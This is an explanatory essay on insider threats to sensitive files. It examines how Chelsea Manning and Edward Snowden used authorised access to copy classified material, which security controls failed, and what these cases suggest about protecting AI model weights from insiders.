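# Low-skill insiders who took more than skilled outside attackers: the cases and their lessons for AI model weights

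## What an insider is, and how access differs from hacking skill

In security, an insider is someone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or information and uses it against the organisation's rules. Insiders caused some of the largest known losses of secrets, and several of the best-known cases required little or no hacking skill. Chelsea Manning, a US Army analyst, and Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, took classified files from networks that foreign intelligence services had strong reasons to attack. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, took documents about the company's AI hardware. Companies that build advanced AI models face the same kind of risk, because a trained model is a set of files that someone with access could copy.

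An insider who could not break into a computer can take what well-funded attackers fail to reach, mostly because the insider already has the access that those attackers spend their money trying to get. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, collects some public figures on attackers' resources: at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in the US defence budget for 2020, an implied Chinese workforce of more than 175,000 hackers, and an alleged $400 million to $800 million a year in North Korea.

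An outside attacker is a person or group that starts with no authorised access. To steal a file from a company's internal server, the outsider has to find a device or account that offers a way in, run code on it or steal a password, gain higher privileges, locate the file, get past its protections, and copy it out without setting off an alarm. An employee whose job involves the file can already open it. RAND lists 38 methods that could help someone steal an AI model, in nine categories that run from unpatched software to armed break-in, and an outside attacker may need to combine several.

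### Access, offensive skill and professional skill

Access is what a person has permission to read, copy or enter. Hacking skill is the ability to defeat technical defences. Up to a point, more of one makes up for less of the other, and someone with enough access needs no hacking skill.

Hacking skill is also separate from being good at one's job. An excellent engineer may steal documents by simply copying them, as any office worker could. Job skill still matters to the theft, because it is usually why the person has access, and it helps them judge which of many thousands of documents are worth taking. System administrators are harder to classify because their daily work includes bypassing restrictions that bind everyone else. For them, the useful test is whether they defeated a barrier or used a permission the organisation had given them.

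The US Secret Service (2004) examined 23 incidents at banks and other financial firms, carried out by 26 insiders between 1996 and 2002. In 87% of the incidents the insiders used simple, legitimate user commands, and in 78% they were authorised users with active accounts. They mostly exploited business rules and company policies, and had little or no technical expertise. This sample from one industry is too small and old to show what share of insiders at an AI company would be unskilled, but it does show that people without technical expertise could do serious damage. The largest loss was nearly $700 million, according to CU Times' *Greed Most Common Reason for Insider Crimes in Financial Services* (2004), a trade-press account of the study.

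Nearly all such evidence has a selection problem. Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021), at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, maintain a collection of more than 3,000 insider incidents, all of which ended in a conviction or a finding of liability. They acknowledge that such records cover only incidents that somebody detected and could investigate. Insiders with the skill to erase their traces are less likely to appear in them. The record therefore supports the claim that low skill is often enough, but it is much weaker evidence of how skilled insiders are on average. Insiders are also not the main source of attacks. In a 2017 US survey that Gardner and colleagues cite, organisations attributed 20% of electronic crime events to known or suspected insiders, though 30% of respondents thought that insider attacks did more damage than outside ones.

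### Who counts as an insider

Official definitions tend to be wider than the one above. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources, including contractors, vendors and repair staff as well as employees. Gardner and colleagues use "insider" for anyone with present or past access, and "malicious insider" only for someone who intends harm. The Intelligence and National Security Alliance's definition (INSA, 2015) covers people who act against law or policy, knowingly or not.

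Intent to harm is an awkward test for these cases, because a leaker may sincerely believe that publication does good and still have broken the rules under which they held the material. It is also much easier to establish whether someone broke a rule than what they wanted. The wide reading of "access" is still worth keeping, because a researcher who is not an employee but receives a confidential file on agreed terms has authorised access to it and can misuse it just as an employee can.

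Some cases are harder to classify. Someone who logs in with a stolen password is an outside attacker, even though the system records a legitimate user. A spy who applies for a job and gets it becomes an insider on the first day. RAND lists such "candidate placement" among the methods of human intelligence, along with bribery and extortion. CISA has a category of "collusive" threats for insiders who work with someone outside. One operation can therefore involve both insiders and outsiders, as when a foreign intelligence service pays an employee for access.

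Insiders also differ in how willingly they act. Malicious insiders act on purpose, for their own benefit or out of a grievance. Careless insiders cause a loss without meaning to. CISA separates negligence, where the person knows the policy and ignores it, from accidents, such as sending a document to a mistyped address. Coerced insiders act on purpose but under pressure. Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) describes the risk that authoritarian governments will press their own citizens at American technology companies into spying. A coerced employee may have no debts, no grievance and an excellent record, so screening for disloyalty could easily miss them, and the commands they type look the same as a willing thief's.

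The cases below involve deliberate insiders because they show more clearly what access can do by itself. Carelessness is very common (in one survey that Gardner and colleagues quote, 78% of respondents said users had exposed sensitive data by accident), but it often only opens a way in for an outside attacker, who then needs skill to exploit it.

Their purposes vary too. Some leak material to journalists or post it online, some steal it to help a new employer or start a company, and some spy for a state. These motives can mix, as when an engineer takes trade secrets to a start-up in a country whose government wants the technology. The purpose affects how the organisation finds out. After publication, the victim knows that something is gone, though perhaps not how much. A thief who wants a commercial advantage would rather the old employer never knew, and a spy may want to keep the job and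 the access for years. People disagree, often strongly, about whether particular leaks were justified, given what they revealed and what harm followed, but the answer doesn't change how the person was able to take the material.

### Model weights, and why nobody can recall a copy

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. RAND singles them out because they combine the results of the computing, data and algorithmic improvements that went into training. Estimates it cited in 2024 put the training cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 at $78 million and of Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million. A thief who copies the weights avoids that expense. To run the model, according to RAND, the thief needs only the weights, computing power and the model's architecture, which is the structure into which the numbers fit. RAND priced the computing at less than half a cent per thousand tokens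 (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

A company that offers a model over the internet can watch how customers use it, refuse requests and close accounts. It can do none of this with a copy on someone else's machines. Recovering that copy would not solve the problem, because anyone who has held it could have made others that work exactly as well. A court might order a known holder to delete the files, but that would not remove copies nobody has traced. RAND wrote in 2024 that a developer had already lost control of one of the most capable models of its time in at least one case, and arguably two.

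Their size makes weights harder to steal than the documents insiders have usually taken. RAND put the weights of leading models in the terabytes and expected them to grow, which makes unauthorised copying easier to spot. Moving that much data out of an organisation takes time, but not a prohibitive amount, since a connection of one gigabit per second carries a terabyte in a little over two hours. Knowledge of how to build a model is less bulky. A companion study, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, describes that knowledge as scattered across code, documents, experiments and people's heads, and notes that some of it can be passed on in a brief conversation. A thief can use either the weights or the knowledge quickly. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, told Axios that someone who steals chip secrets still has to find the resources to build the chips, whereas stolen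 AI code can be put to new use fairly fast.

### Ranking attackers, and two basic controls

No company can defend everything against everyone, and the measures that stop an amateur will not stop an intelligence service. A tiered adversary scheme ranks attackers by level and matches a level of defence to each. It mainly gives companies and governments a shared way to discuss which attackers a given system should withstand. RAND's scheme has five levels, each including all the capacities of the levels below it. RAND acknowledges that it simplifies by combining funding, expertise, workforce, infrastructure and any access the attacker already has into a single scale. That works tolerably for outside groups, where these tend to rise together, but an insider may have a great deal of access and almost none of the others.

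Least privilege, the rule that each person gets only the access their job needs, comes up repeatedly in work on insiders. Gardner and colleagues report that some thefts of intellectual property involved salespeople who had no good reason to have access to products under development. They also describe how permissions pile up when people change posts, because organisations grant the access the new post requires and forget to withdraw the access the old one required. Least privilege can't keep a file from someone whose job requires it.

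Multi-party authorisation addresses that gap by requiring at least two people to approve a sensitive action, much as some banks require two officials to sign a large cheque. In one case in the Carnegie Mellon collection, an executive director controlled both the bank accounts and the accounting system. He wrote cheques to himself and changed the payees' names in the records, and nobody else had to verify the changes. Multi-party authorisation fails if the approvers collude. It is also weak if it exists only as a written policy. Gardner and colleagues warn that staff can easily get round a separation of duties that no technical measure enforces.

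### Five questions for each case

The cases differ in era, material and motive, so the same questions apply to each of them:

1. What access did the person hold? This covers what they could open, and also whether their job required it and where they could open it from. The last point has grown in importance. CISA revised its insider guidance in 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reports that the new material deals with how hybrid and remote work change an organisation's control over access.

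2. What offensive skill did the person use? Copying, printing and photographing require none. Borrowing a colleague's password or dodging a monitoring tool takes some ingenuity but little technical ability. Finding and exploiting an unknown software flaw takes a lot.

3. How did the material leave? In the Carnegie Mellon collection the commonest route was email, with 141 incidents, followed by removable media such as USB sticks (90), paper (80), the web (61) and speech (42). Most of these are everyday ways of moving information. A terabyte of model weights would not fit through several of them.

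4. Who noticed, and when? In the Secret Service's study of financial firms, CU Times reported, non-automated procedures caught 61% of the cases, and 70% of the incidents happened during normal business hours. For a secret that nobody can recall, the timing is decisive: detection after the copy has left may lead to an arrest, but it does not undo the loss.

5. Which control would have mattered? Hindsight makes this one easy to answer badly, because there is always some rule that would have blocked the exact route the person took. A person who finds email blocked may turn to paper. A fair answer has to name a control that would have stopped this insider across the likely alternatives, and that colleagues with the same job could have worked under. Brandon Pugh, of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Axios that much insider theft is hard to catch short of constant cameras or checks every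 time staff leave the building.

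## Chelsea Manning and the classified military network, 2010

Chelsea Manning, a junior US Army soldier, copied several hundred thousand military and diplomatic records in late 2009 and early 2010 and gave most of them to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes secret documents from anonymous sources. She had joined in 2007, under the name Bradley Manning, and trained as an all-source intelligence analyst, a job that involves combining many kinds of reports into assessments for commanders. In October 2009 she deployed to Forward Operating Base Hammer in Iraq with a brigade of the 10th Mountain Division. The US Army Court of Criminal Appeals, ruling on her appeal in 2018 (*United States v. Manning*), called her an excellent analyst for her rank and experience.

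The Army had given Manning nearly all the access she needed. She held a security clearance, and before she deployed she obtained a higher one that covered more sensitive material. Her job included downloading reports of incidents in the war and plotting them on maps, so it was not odd for her to collect classified records in quantity. She also knew the rules. In 2008 she signed two non-disclosure agreements and made a slide show that advised against posting sensitive information on the internet. Thomas Ferguson, a senior Pentagon intelligence official, told the Senate's homeland security committee in March 2011 that her rank was not really the issue, because the military based access on a person's mission (*Information Sharing in the Era of WikiLeaks*, hearing transcript, 2012).

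### A network built for sharing

Nearly all the records came from SIPRNet, the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network, which the Defense Department created in the mid-1990s. In *Joint Statement for the Record*, their written evidence to the same hearing, Teresa Takai, the department's chief information officer, and Ferguson (2011) compared it to a classified internet. The network connected about 2,000 locations and had 400,000 to 500,000 users in the department, each cleared to Secret level. Physical protection and encryption guarded every connection. Once inside, users could search by subject and get links to whatever other organisations had opened to the wider network. Some sites required passwords, but Takai and Ferguson acknowledged that a large amount of data had little or no access control.

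The openness was deliberate. The 9/11 Commission concluded that government agencies had failed to share what they knew, and Congress passed several laws to make them share more. Senator Susan Collins, who co-wrote the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, told the hearing that the "need to share" must replace the "need to know", the older rule that people see a secret only if their work requires it. Net-Centric Diplomacy, the database that exposed the State Department's reporting, dates to 2006, according to the Foreign Service Journal (2011). It let SIPRNet users search diplomatic cables, the messages between Washington and its embassies. Patrick Kennedy, the State Department's Under Secretary for Management, told the senators that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies had asked for this arrangement and paid for it.

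Collins asked why a private in Iraq could read cables about countries unrelated to the job. Kennedy replied that the State Department could not sensibly decide which individuals in 65 agencies should see which cable, and that each agency was responsible for controlling its own people's access. Ferguson said that the owners of each SIPRNet site decided who could get in. So each department could treat choosing individual readers as someone else's job. Manning later said that her boss had recommended the database in late 2009 as possibly useful for their analysis, and that she read the cables about Iraq before exploring the rest.

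### What she took

The first and largest batch consisted of incident reports from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, covering 2004 to 2009. Manning burned them to a compact disc in the secure room where she worked, carried the disc to her quarters, and copied the files to her laptop and then to a memory card. She uploaded them to WikiLeaks while on leave in Maryland in early 2010.

Back in Iraq, she looked for more to leak, guided partly by what WikiLeaks wanted. She searched government databases for the kinds of material it had published requests for. From online chats with WikiLeaks, she learned that it was interested in a dispute between Britain, the Netherlands and Iceland, and she found a cable about it. In March she asked Julian Assange, who led WikiLeaks, whether assessments of the prisoners at Guantánamo Bay would be valuable, and sent them after he said yes. She included a U.S. Army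 counterintelligence report on WikiLeaks, in which analysts had warned about insiders who leak secrets for a cause.

| Material | Approximate size | When WikiLeaks published it |
|---|---|---|
| Cable from the US embassy in Reykjavik | 1 document | February 2010 |
| Army report on WikiLeaks | 1 report | 15 March 2010 |
| Video of a 2007 helicopter attack in Baghdad | 1 video | 5 April 2010 |
| Incident reports from Afghanistan | 90,000 | From late July 2010 |
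| Incident reports from Iraq | 400,000 | Late October 2010 |
| State Department cables | 250,000 | November 2010 to September 2011 |
| Assessments of Guantánamo prisoners | 700 | April 2011 |

She also sent WikiLeaks an official investigation into an airstrike. In May 2010, after WikiLeaks asked for military email addresses, she downloaded about 74,000 of them. Prosecutors produced no evidence that she passed them on.

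### How much skill it took

Manning used her own account and its permissions. SIPRNet has no direct link to the public internet (an air gap), and she crossed that gap by carrying discs out of the room. In online chats she described bringing in rewritable discs labelled as music, erasing the songs and filling the discs with compressed data. She wrote that colleagues were watching videos and burning their own discs, and that she did not have to hide anything. This is her own description, but Ferguson also told the senators that people at her level had not followed security rules.

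The only specialised tool Manning used was Wget, a free program that downloads files from web servers automatically. She put it on her workstation without permission in late March 2010. Users ordinarily got cables by clicking through the State Department's web portal and saving them one at a time. Wget contacted the server directly and ran in the background while she did other work. At 30 seconds each, saving 250,000 cables by hand would have taken more than 2,000 hours, or about five months of 14-hour days. Wget made it practical to take nearly the whole database, but she could already have opened every cable it downloaded.

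One of Manning's convictions was under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, which covers people who exceed their authorised access to a computer. Her lawyers argued that she had a right to see the cables and that using the wrong program did not take it away. The U.S. Army Court of Criminal Appeals disagreed, holding that she had obtained the files in an unauthorised manner, although the judges added that clicking through the portal by hand would have raised "a different issue". The US Supreme Court read the statute more narrowly in 2021, in a case about a police officer, so a court might now decide this count differently. Manning broke a rule about software and bypassed a web page, but the Army court's ruling does not describe her breaking any technical lock.

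In early March 2010, Manning asked Assange how to get past SIPRNet's security so that she could browse it anonymously. That might have taken real expertise, but she wanted it for concealment, as she already had access to the documents.

### How the Army found out

On 20 May 2010 Manning began an encrypted chat with Adrian Lamo, a hacker known for breaking into the networks of large companies, and told him what she had done. Lamo reported her to law enforcement on 25 May, and the Army had her in custody in Iraq by about 30 May.

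By then WikiLeaks had posted the Reykjavik cable, the Army's report and the helicopter video. Those releases showed that somebody was leaking, but Lamo's report gave investigators a name. Collins complained that her credit card company could spot an odd purchase almost at once, while the military had missed more than 250,000 downloads in under two months. Investigators later recovered records of Manning's searches and her use of Wget, a memory card holding the incident reports, and chats that had survived her attempts to wipe her laptop. These traces helped convict her, but nobody had been examining them while she was copying.

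The arrest also came too late to protect the files. WikiLeaks published all of the large collections after Manning was in custody. According to *Statement of Ambassador Patrick Kennedy* (2011), the State Department told its ambassadors in August 2010 to learn what was in the cable database in case it became public. The department cut off SIPRNet's access to the database only in November, when the release was imminent.

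### Charges, verdict and sentence

In March 2011, the U.S. Army (2011) charged Manning with 22 offences. Several were under the Espionage Act, the 1917 law on the handling of national defence information. The most serious was aiding the enemy, which carried a possible life sentence. Manning pleaded guilty to ten lesser offences in February 2013 and stood trial on the rest that June before a military judge, Colonel Denise Lind, without a jury.

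Lind had ruled that to convict Manning of aiding the enemy, prosecutors must prove she knew the enemy could get the information through WikiLeaks. They presented evidence that Osama bin Laden had asked for the Afghan reports and received them. But on 30 July 2013 Lind acquitted Manning of that charge and of one count of transmitting defence information. Lind convicted her of the other 20 offences, including six under the Espionage Act and five of stealing government property.

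Manning's theft convictions raised the question of whether copying files counts as theft when the owner still has them. The same question arises for AI models. Her lawyers argued that she had stolen nothing because the government never lost its own copies. The appeal judges held that a duplicate is also a government record, and that by taking duplicates to give away she had deprived the government of its exclusive use of the information. They also accepted evidence of the classified material's value in a "thieves' market", meaning the price that foreign intelligence services might pay. Manning had told Lamo that she could have sold it to Russia or China.

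On 21 August 2013 Lind sentenced Manning to 35 years' imprisonment and a dishonourable discharge. Lind took 112 days off the sentence because Manning's detention before trial had been harsher than necessary. President Barack Obama commuted the sentence on 17 January 2017 to time served plus 120 days, and Manning left prison that May, about seven years after her arrest. In 2018 the appeal court upheld the convictions but reduced one because the judges doubted that the email addresses were worth more than $1,000.

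### The dispute over harm

In March 2011 Takai and Ferguson wrote that the releases had damaged national security and endangered people who had sought to cooperate with the United States, but that the full impact might not be evident for some time. Kennedy told the hearing that some foreign governments had become less willing to share information. The committee's chairman, Senator Joseph Lieberman, said foreign leaders would say, only half joking, that they hoped a conversation would not appear on WikiLeaks. Homeland Security Today quotes Ashden Fein, who prosecuted Manning, as saying that many senior officials testified under oath about damage they had observed themselves.

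Other official statements suggest a smaller effect. Two days after the first large release of cables, Defense Secretary Robert Gates said he thought the consequences for foreign policy were "fairly modest". Robert Carr, a retired brigadier general who had led the Pentagon's task force on the leaked files, testified at Manning's sentencing hearing in 2013 that the task force had found no specific example of anyone killed because the files named them.

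These statements conflict less than they seem to. A leaked document can endanger an informant without leading to a death, particularly if the government has time to warn or move the person. The loss of diplomatic confidence that Kennedy described is plausible but very hard to measure, and the officials reporting it had an interest in showing that leaks do damage. The evidence for risk and embarrassment is stronger than the evidence for lives lost.

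### What was missing at the base

Gates ordered two internal reviews in August 2010. The reviewers found that units in forward areas relied too heavily on removable storage, that the department needed to define more clearly who should deal with insiders, and that it had limited means of spotting unusual behaviour on classified networks.

Removable storage is the clearest failure. The military had shut off USB sticks after the Agent.btz malware infection of 2008, but it left CD writers working in Iraq. Ferguson said that many agencies in the United States had closed such ports a decade or more earlier. Commanders in the war zone wanted staff to be able to move data quickly between American and allied systems, and he told the senators that "we took a risk".

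The monitoring software that might have caught her had not reached the war zone either. The Pentagon began installing the Host Based Security System in 2008, and at the time of the leak it ran on about 40% of the relevant systems in the United States. Ferguson blamed the delay in Iraq on the mix of computers there, which each needed separate treatment. He also said the department had focused mostly on outside intruders. Collins pointed out that a 2007 law she had helped write already required military and intelligence agencies to install audit tools on classified systems.

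Other controls existed on paper. Manning installed Wget despite having signed a policy that banned unauthorised software. In *US v Pfc. Manning, Secretary of the Army 15-6*, the journalist O'Brien relays a Washington Post report that an Army investigation found Manning's immediate supervisors had not followed procedures for securing the room where she worked. O'Brien also records testimony from Captain Thomas Cherepko, the brigade's information security officer, that a general had sent him a letter about the room's security.

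Her superiors may have missed chances to withdraw her access. Collins cited press reports of mental health problems, an assault on colleagues and a recommendation that she not go to the front. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *Inside the Ring*, an Army investigation found several lapses in security and personnel procedures that let her stay in the service and reach classified documents. Ferguson would not discuss her case directly, but he acknowledged that supervisors lacked the training to recognise warning signs and that some feared a report would reflect badly on them. Withdrawing her clearance would have worked whatever tool or disc she used, but only if done before she started copying.

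Restrictions on bulk copying seem the most likely of these controls to have made a difference without stopping her colleagues from working. By March 2011 the department had disabled writing to removable media on about 88% of SIPRNet computers. The rest could still write to it under strict controls, such as designated machines that needed two people to operate them, a form of multi-party authorisation. Ferguson said that units could still move data as fast as before. An insider could still have carried out a few printed pages or remembered a conversation, but 250,000 cables, at one sheet each, would fill 500 reams of paper.

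### Sharing against confining

Cutting access is harder than blocking discs, because it can bring back the failures to share information that the reforms after 2001 were meant to solve. Lieberman warned against taking "an axe to a problem that requires a scalpel". He and Collins cited a 2009 shooting at Fort Hood, a Texas army base, as a recent case in which officials had failed to share relevant information. Both favoured role-based access, under which a person's post determines which files they can open. Collins added that defining roles too narrowly would shut out analysts who needed the information.

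The Pentagon planned to give all SIPRNet users smart cards by the end of 2012, so that each system could identify who was requesting a file and eventually check that person's role. Takai and Ferguson wrote that such controls could stop a financial analyst from reading large amounts of intelligence, but that a general intelligence analyst would still need "enormous amounts of data". Manning was an intelligence analyst. Tighter role-based access might well have kept her from the Iceland cable and the Guantánamo files, but she would probably still have had the Iraq reports, which she plotted on maps in her job.

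The State Department partly avoided the dilemma. Kennedy told the Senate committee that while about 250,000 cables were going into the shared database, the department sent 2.4 million to other agencies through its older system, which delivers cables to each agency on the subjects it has requested. After the leak, the department kept that system running and moved the database to a more restricted network. It also considered a search tool that would show only a cable's subject line and similar details, and readers would request the text through their own agency. This would let an analyst find out that a document existed without being able to copy the collection.

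### Executive Order 13587

Obama formally responded on 7 October 2011 with *Executive Order 13587* (Obama, 2011). Its opening policy still calls for agencies to share classified information immediately with authorised users around the world, and to do so securely. The order applies to federal agencies that use classified networks. Each must appoint a senior official to oversee how it shares and protects classified information, run a programme to detect and prevent insider threats, and assess its own compliance, according to *Obama Announces New Classified Information Safeguards*, a military news report from DVIDS.

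The order also set up central bodies, because inconsistent practice between departments had been part of the problem. It created a steering committee to coordinate the agencies and a new office to safeguard classified information. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *White House issues order to plug future WikiLeaks*, the Defense Department and the National Security Agency (NSA) became jointly responsible for technical standards and compliance checks. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence were to lead a task force to develop a government-wide programme against insider threats.

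In the Pentagon's answers to follow-up questions from the hearing (Federation of American Scientists, 2012), Takai and Ferguson said that military cyber staff had already begun monitoring SIPRNet and could report certain kinds of anomalous behaviour. They thought users' knowledge of the monitoring would itself deter "willful mischief". That is reasonable for someone who fears being caught, but Manning had left a long trail under her own account, and monitoring would have deterred her only if she believed somebody was reading it.

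While Manning was serving her sentence, Homeland Security Today reported that Government Accountability Office auditors had found a mixed record at the Defense Department in carrying out the reforms. By then Edward Snowden had taken classified files from the NSA, one of the two bodies the order had made responsible for technical safeguards.

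## Edward Snowden at the National Security Agency, 2013

Between July 2012 and May 2013, Edward Snowden copied classified files from the networks of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government. He worked for private contractors at the agency's Hawaii site, first as a system administrator and for the last two months as an analyst. On 5 June 2013 the Guardian published the first article based on the files, revealing that the NSA was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. Snowden named himself as the source four days later in Hong Kong and flew to Moscow on 23 June. American prosecutors charged him with espionage-related crimes, but he stayed in Russia, so no court has tested the evidence.

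The most detailed official account is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016). Committee staff spent two years on it and had the NSA's own reconstruction of Snowden's methods. To avoid disturbing a future trial, they did not interview Snowden or his colleagues, and relied instead on officials who had read reports of interviews with the colleagues. The committee was hostile to Snowden, calling him "a serial exaggerator and fabricator", and critics called its conclusions biased, according to The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016). Some of the criticism is fair. For example, the executive summary states flatly that Snowden never earned a high-school equivalency diploma, but according to a footnote, one of his associates claimed to have seen official records showing that he did. The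 review is more reliable on what the agency's computers recorded than on Snowden's character.

### The jobs in Hawaii

Snowden joined the CIA in 2006 in an entry-level job maintaining telecommunications systems. He clashed repeatedly with his supervisors, and in 2009 he left for an NSA contractor that Dell soon bought. The NSA checked the intelligence agencies' shared clearance database on 31 March 2009 and found nothing against him. About three weeks later the CIA added an entry to his record, but the NSA did not see it. When Dell tried to move him to CIA work in 2010, the CIA refused because of that entry, yet he kept his clearance. A contractor then did his periodic background check without speaking to his CIA supervisors. The only character references it spoke to were the two he had supplied, his mother and his girlfriend. The committee could not say whether the NSA would have treated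 him differently had it known more.

In March 2012 Snowden moved to Hawaii as a system administrator for Dell. His job included moving large numbers of files between the servers NSA staff used to share documents. In June he installed a software patch that crashed servers at several sites, argued by email with the manager who complained, and was rebuked for copying in a senior executive. He began the mass downloads on 12 July.

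Snowden later said his breaking point was the March 2013 testimony to Congress by James Clapper, the director of national intelligence. The downloads had started eight months earlier, which undercuts his chronology. But the committee implied that the quarrel over the patch motivated him, and the earlier start does not prove that either. One colleague from an earlier posting remembered him saying the government had overreached on surveillance.

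### An administrator's access and an analyst's

An agency can, at least in principle, limit an analyst's access to the subjects the job covers. An administrator maintains the machines that hold everyone's files, and needs permission to install software, move data and repair other people's accounts. The NSA calls this privileged access, which its policy defines as a higher level of access than normal processes and system operations need. An administrator may be able to open a document without a business reason to read it, because the system that stores it does not separate permission to maintain a file from permission to read it.

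As an administrator, Snowden could get into the shared servers and personal drives he maintained, but some collections were open only to people working on the subject. In late March 2013 he moved to another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, as an analyst studying foreign networks for the NSA centre that helps defend American military systems. The committee found that this job let him reach more documents than before, many of which he took.

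Snowden's new desk as an analyst lacked the type of computer he had been using to get files out, so he drove twenty minutes back to his old building after hours and used his former desk. He had no work reason to be there. The new job gave him access to the documents, but he could take them out this way only because nobody had withdrawn his access to the old desk when he changed posts. Gardner and colleagues describe the same failure in private companies.

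### How he took the files

According to the House Intelligence Committee, none of Snowden's methods for gathering files "required advanced computer skills". He began with DownThemAll and Wget, two programs that download many files at once. Manning had also used Wget but had to smuggle it in, whereas both programs were already on Snowden's classified network for administrators' legitimate use. He gave them lists of addresses, and sometimes wrote simple scripts to produce the lists, for example by working through consecutively numbered internal pages. He copied whatever the tools reached, without selecting for programmes that affected privacy.

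He then used his administrator privileges to search colleagues' personal network drives. Some of the drives belonged to people deciding whether to hire him for another NSA job, and he looked there for files on hiring and promotion. He also asked several colleagues for their credentials.

Snowden gathered the material on his own network drive. At some point in 2012 another administrator noticed that the drive was far larger than most and asked Snowden what he was doing, and he gave an explanation that fitted his duties. The NSA's systems did not flag the traffic, because moving large amounts of data was part of his job.

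Getting the files off the network took more cunning. In August 2012 Snowden asked for a workstation that ran a virtual desktop, hosted on a central server, on top of an ordinary PC. He needed no special approval because NSA Hawaii was switching to virtual desktops and had many of these hybrids, which let it use up PCs it had already bought. Snowden knew that the network logged everything users did on ordinary PCs connected to it, and the committee describes the hybrid arrangement as a loophole that he exploited. The published review redacts the details of the technique, but the committee found no evidence that the NSA had known about the weakness.

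### Was he a low-skill insider?

Snowden was technically able by ordinary standards. He had worked with computers for years and understood the agency's systems well enough to find a gap in its logging. He also passed the NSA's own test of hacking ability, but the committee says he had found the questions and answers among the files he had already taken, so the result doesn't help measure his skill. The NSA office that breaks into foreign networks offered him a job, but he considered the pay too low.

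The theft depended on his role at most steps and on his ability at a few:

| Step | What his position gave him | What he had to add |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading internal pages in bulk | Network access and tools already in place | Simple scripts |
| Searching colleagues' drives | Administrator's privileges | Willingness to misuse them |
| Using a colleague's credentials | A plausible reason to ask | Persuasion and, by the NSA's account, a way of capturing a password |
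| Getting files off the network | A suitable computer on his desk | Knowledge of what the logs missed |
| Reaching further documents | The analyst's job | A successful application |

An administrator of average ability could have done nearly everything in the middle column, while a gifted outside hacker would have had to break in first. Snowden's expertise mattered most for avoiding notice and may explain why he lasted ten months, but a less careful colleague in the same post could still have copied a great deal before anyone asked questions.

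"Low-skill" describes most of the taking accurately, but it is misleading about Snowden himself. It also fits poorly with the use of someone else's certificate to reach files that the agency has refused to the user. That bypasses a barrier, whereas opening a colleague's drive with administrator's privileges abuses a permission. If Snowden captured the password, he used a hacker's technique, though a basic one.

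### How many documents

The committee, like the Pentagon's inspector general, put the total at about 1.5 million documents. They came from the NSA's internal network and from a second Top Secret network that serves all the intelligence agencies. The figure leaves out 374,000 blank documents that Snowden had downloaded from an Army message system, which suggests how indiscriminate the tools were. The committee doubted that even he knew everything he had. By August 2016 the press had published or referred to less than 0.1 per cent of the documents, or fewer than 1,500.

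The 1.5 million figure is the government's assessment of what Snowden removed, and the declassified review does not include the evidence an outsider would need to check it. Snowden has disputed that he took so many. In a 2014 interview with Wired, he said he had tried to leave traces that would let investigators distinguish the files he copied from those he only "touched". Investigators can more easily establish from logs what an account downloaded than what left the building on a particular device.

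It is even less certain how many files reached other people. The Defense Department assessed all 1.5 million as a precaution, while the intelligence agencies examined only a small subset. Snowden insists that he has not shared the full collection with anyone, but the committee cited a senior Russian parliamentarian who said in 2016 that Snowden "did share intelligence" with Russia's government. A politician's remark is weak evidence, and the committee's section on foreign influence is almost entirely censored. It remains unproven whether any foreign service obtained unpublished files from him.

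### Colleagues' credentials

In November 2013 Reuters, citing an unnamed source, said that Snowden might have persuaded 20 to 25 colleagues to give him their logins and passwords by saying he needed them for his work. He denied the story in an online question session the following January, as reported in ABC News' *Edward Snowden Denies 'Stealing' NSA Co-Workers' Passwords* (2014). Euronews' *Edward Snowden defends revelations in online Q&A* (2014) quotes him as saying, "I never stole any passwords, nor did I trick an army of co-workers."

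Less than three weeks later, the NSA told Congress about one case. In the memo *Congressional Notification*, Bauman (2014), the agency's head of legislative affairs, wrote that a civilian employee had admitted to the FBI on 18 June 2013 that he let Snowden use his digital certificate, an electronic credential that proves a user's identity. The employee knew this gave Snowden access that the agency had denied him. He typed his password at Snowden's computer, and Snowden captured it without his knowledge. The employee did not know that Snowden planned to disclose anything. The NSA revoked his clearance, and he resigned in January 2014. The agency also barred a member of the military and a contractor from its premises and information, but Bauman did not say what they had done.

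The memo is much better evidence than an anonymous briefing, since it rests on an admission that led to the employee losing his job. It contradicts the first half of Snowden's denial but not the second, because one colleague, or even three, is not an army. However, the employee had a reason to present himself as deceived rather than complicit, and the memo does not explain how anyone established that Snowden captured the password. The record supports the claim that Snowden used at least one colleague's credentials, but not the figure of 20 to 25.

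### Whether he raised concerns first

Snowden told the European Parliament in March 2014 that he had reported "clearly problematic programs to more than ten distinct officials" and that none of them acted. If he did, the NSA had more than ten chances to notice that an administrator was discontented. The House intelligence committee found no evidence for the claim. The NSA (2016) said, in a statement released with more than 200 internal documents, that it had no record of any email from him raising concerns about its programmes.

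The agency did have one email that came close to a complaint. On 5 April 2013 Snowden asked its lawyers about a training slide that listed laws and presidential executive orders on the same level. He thought that an order could not override a law, and a lawyer replied three days later that he was right. She invited him to call, but he did not. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, treats the email as a question about the slide and not a complaint, and the text supports that reading. Snowden had been in touch with journalists for months when he sent it.

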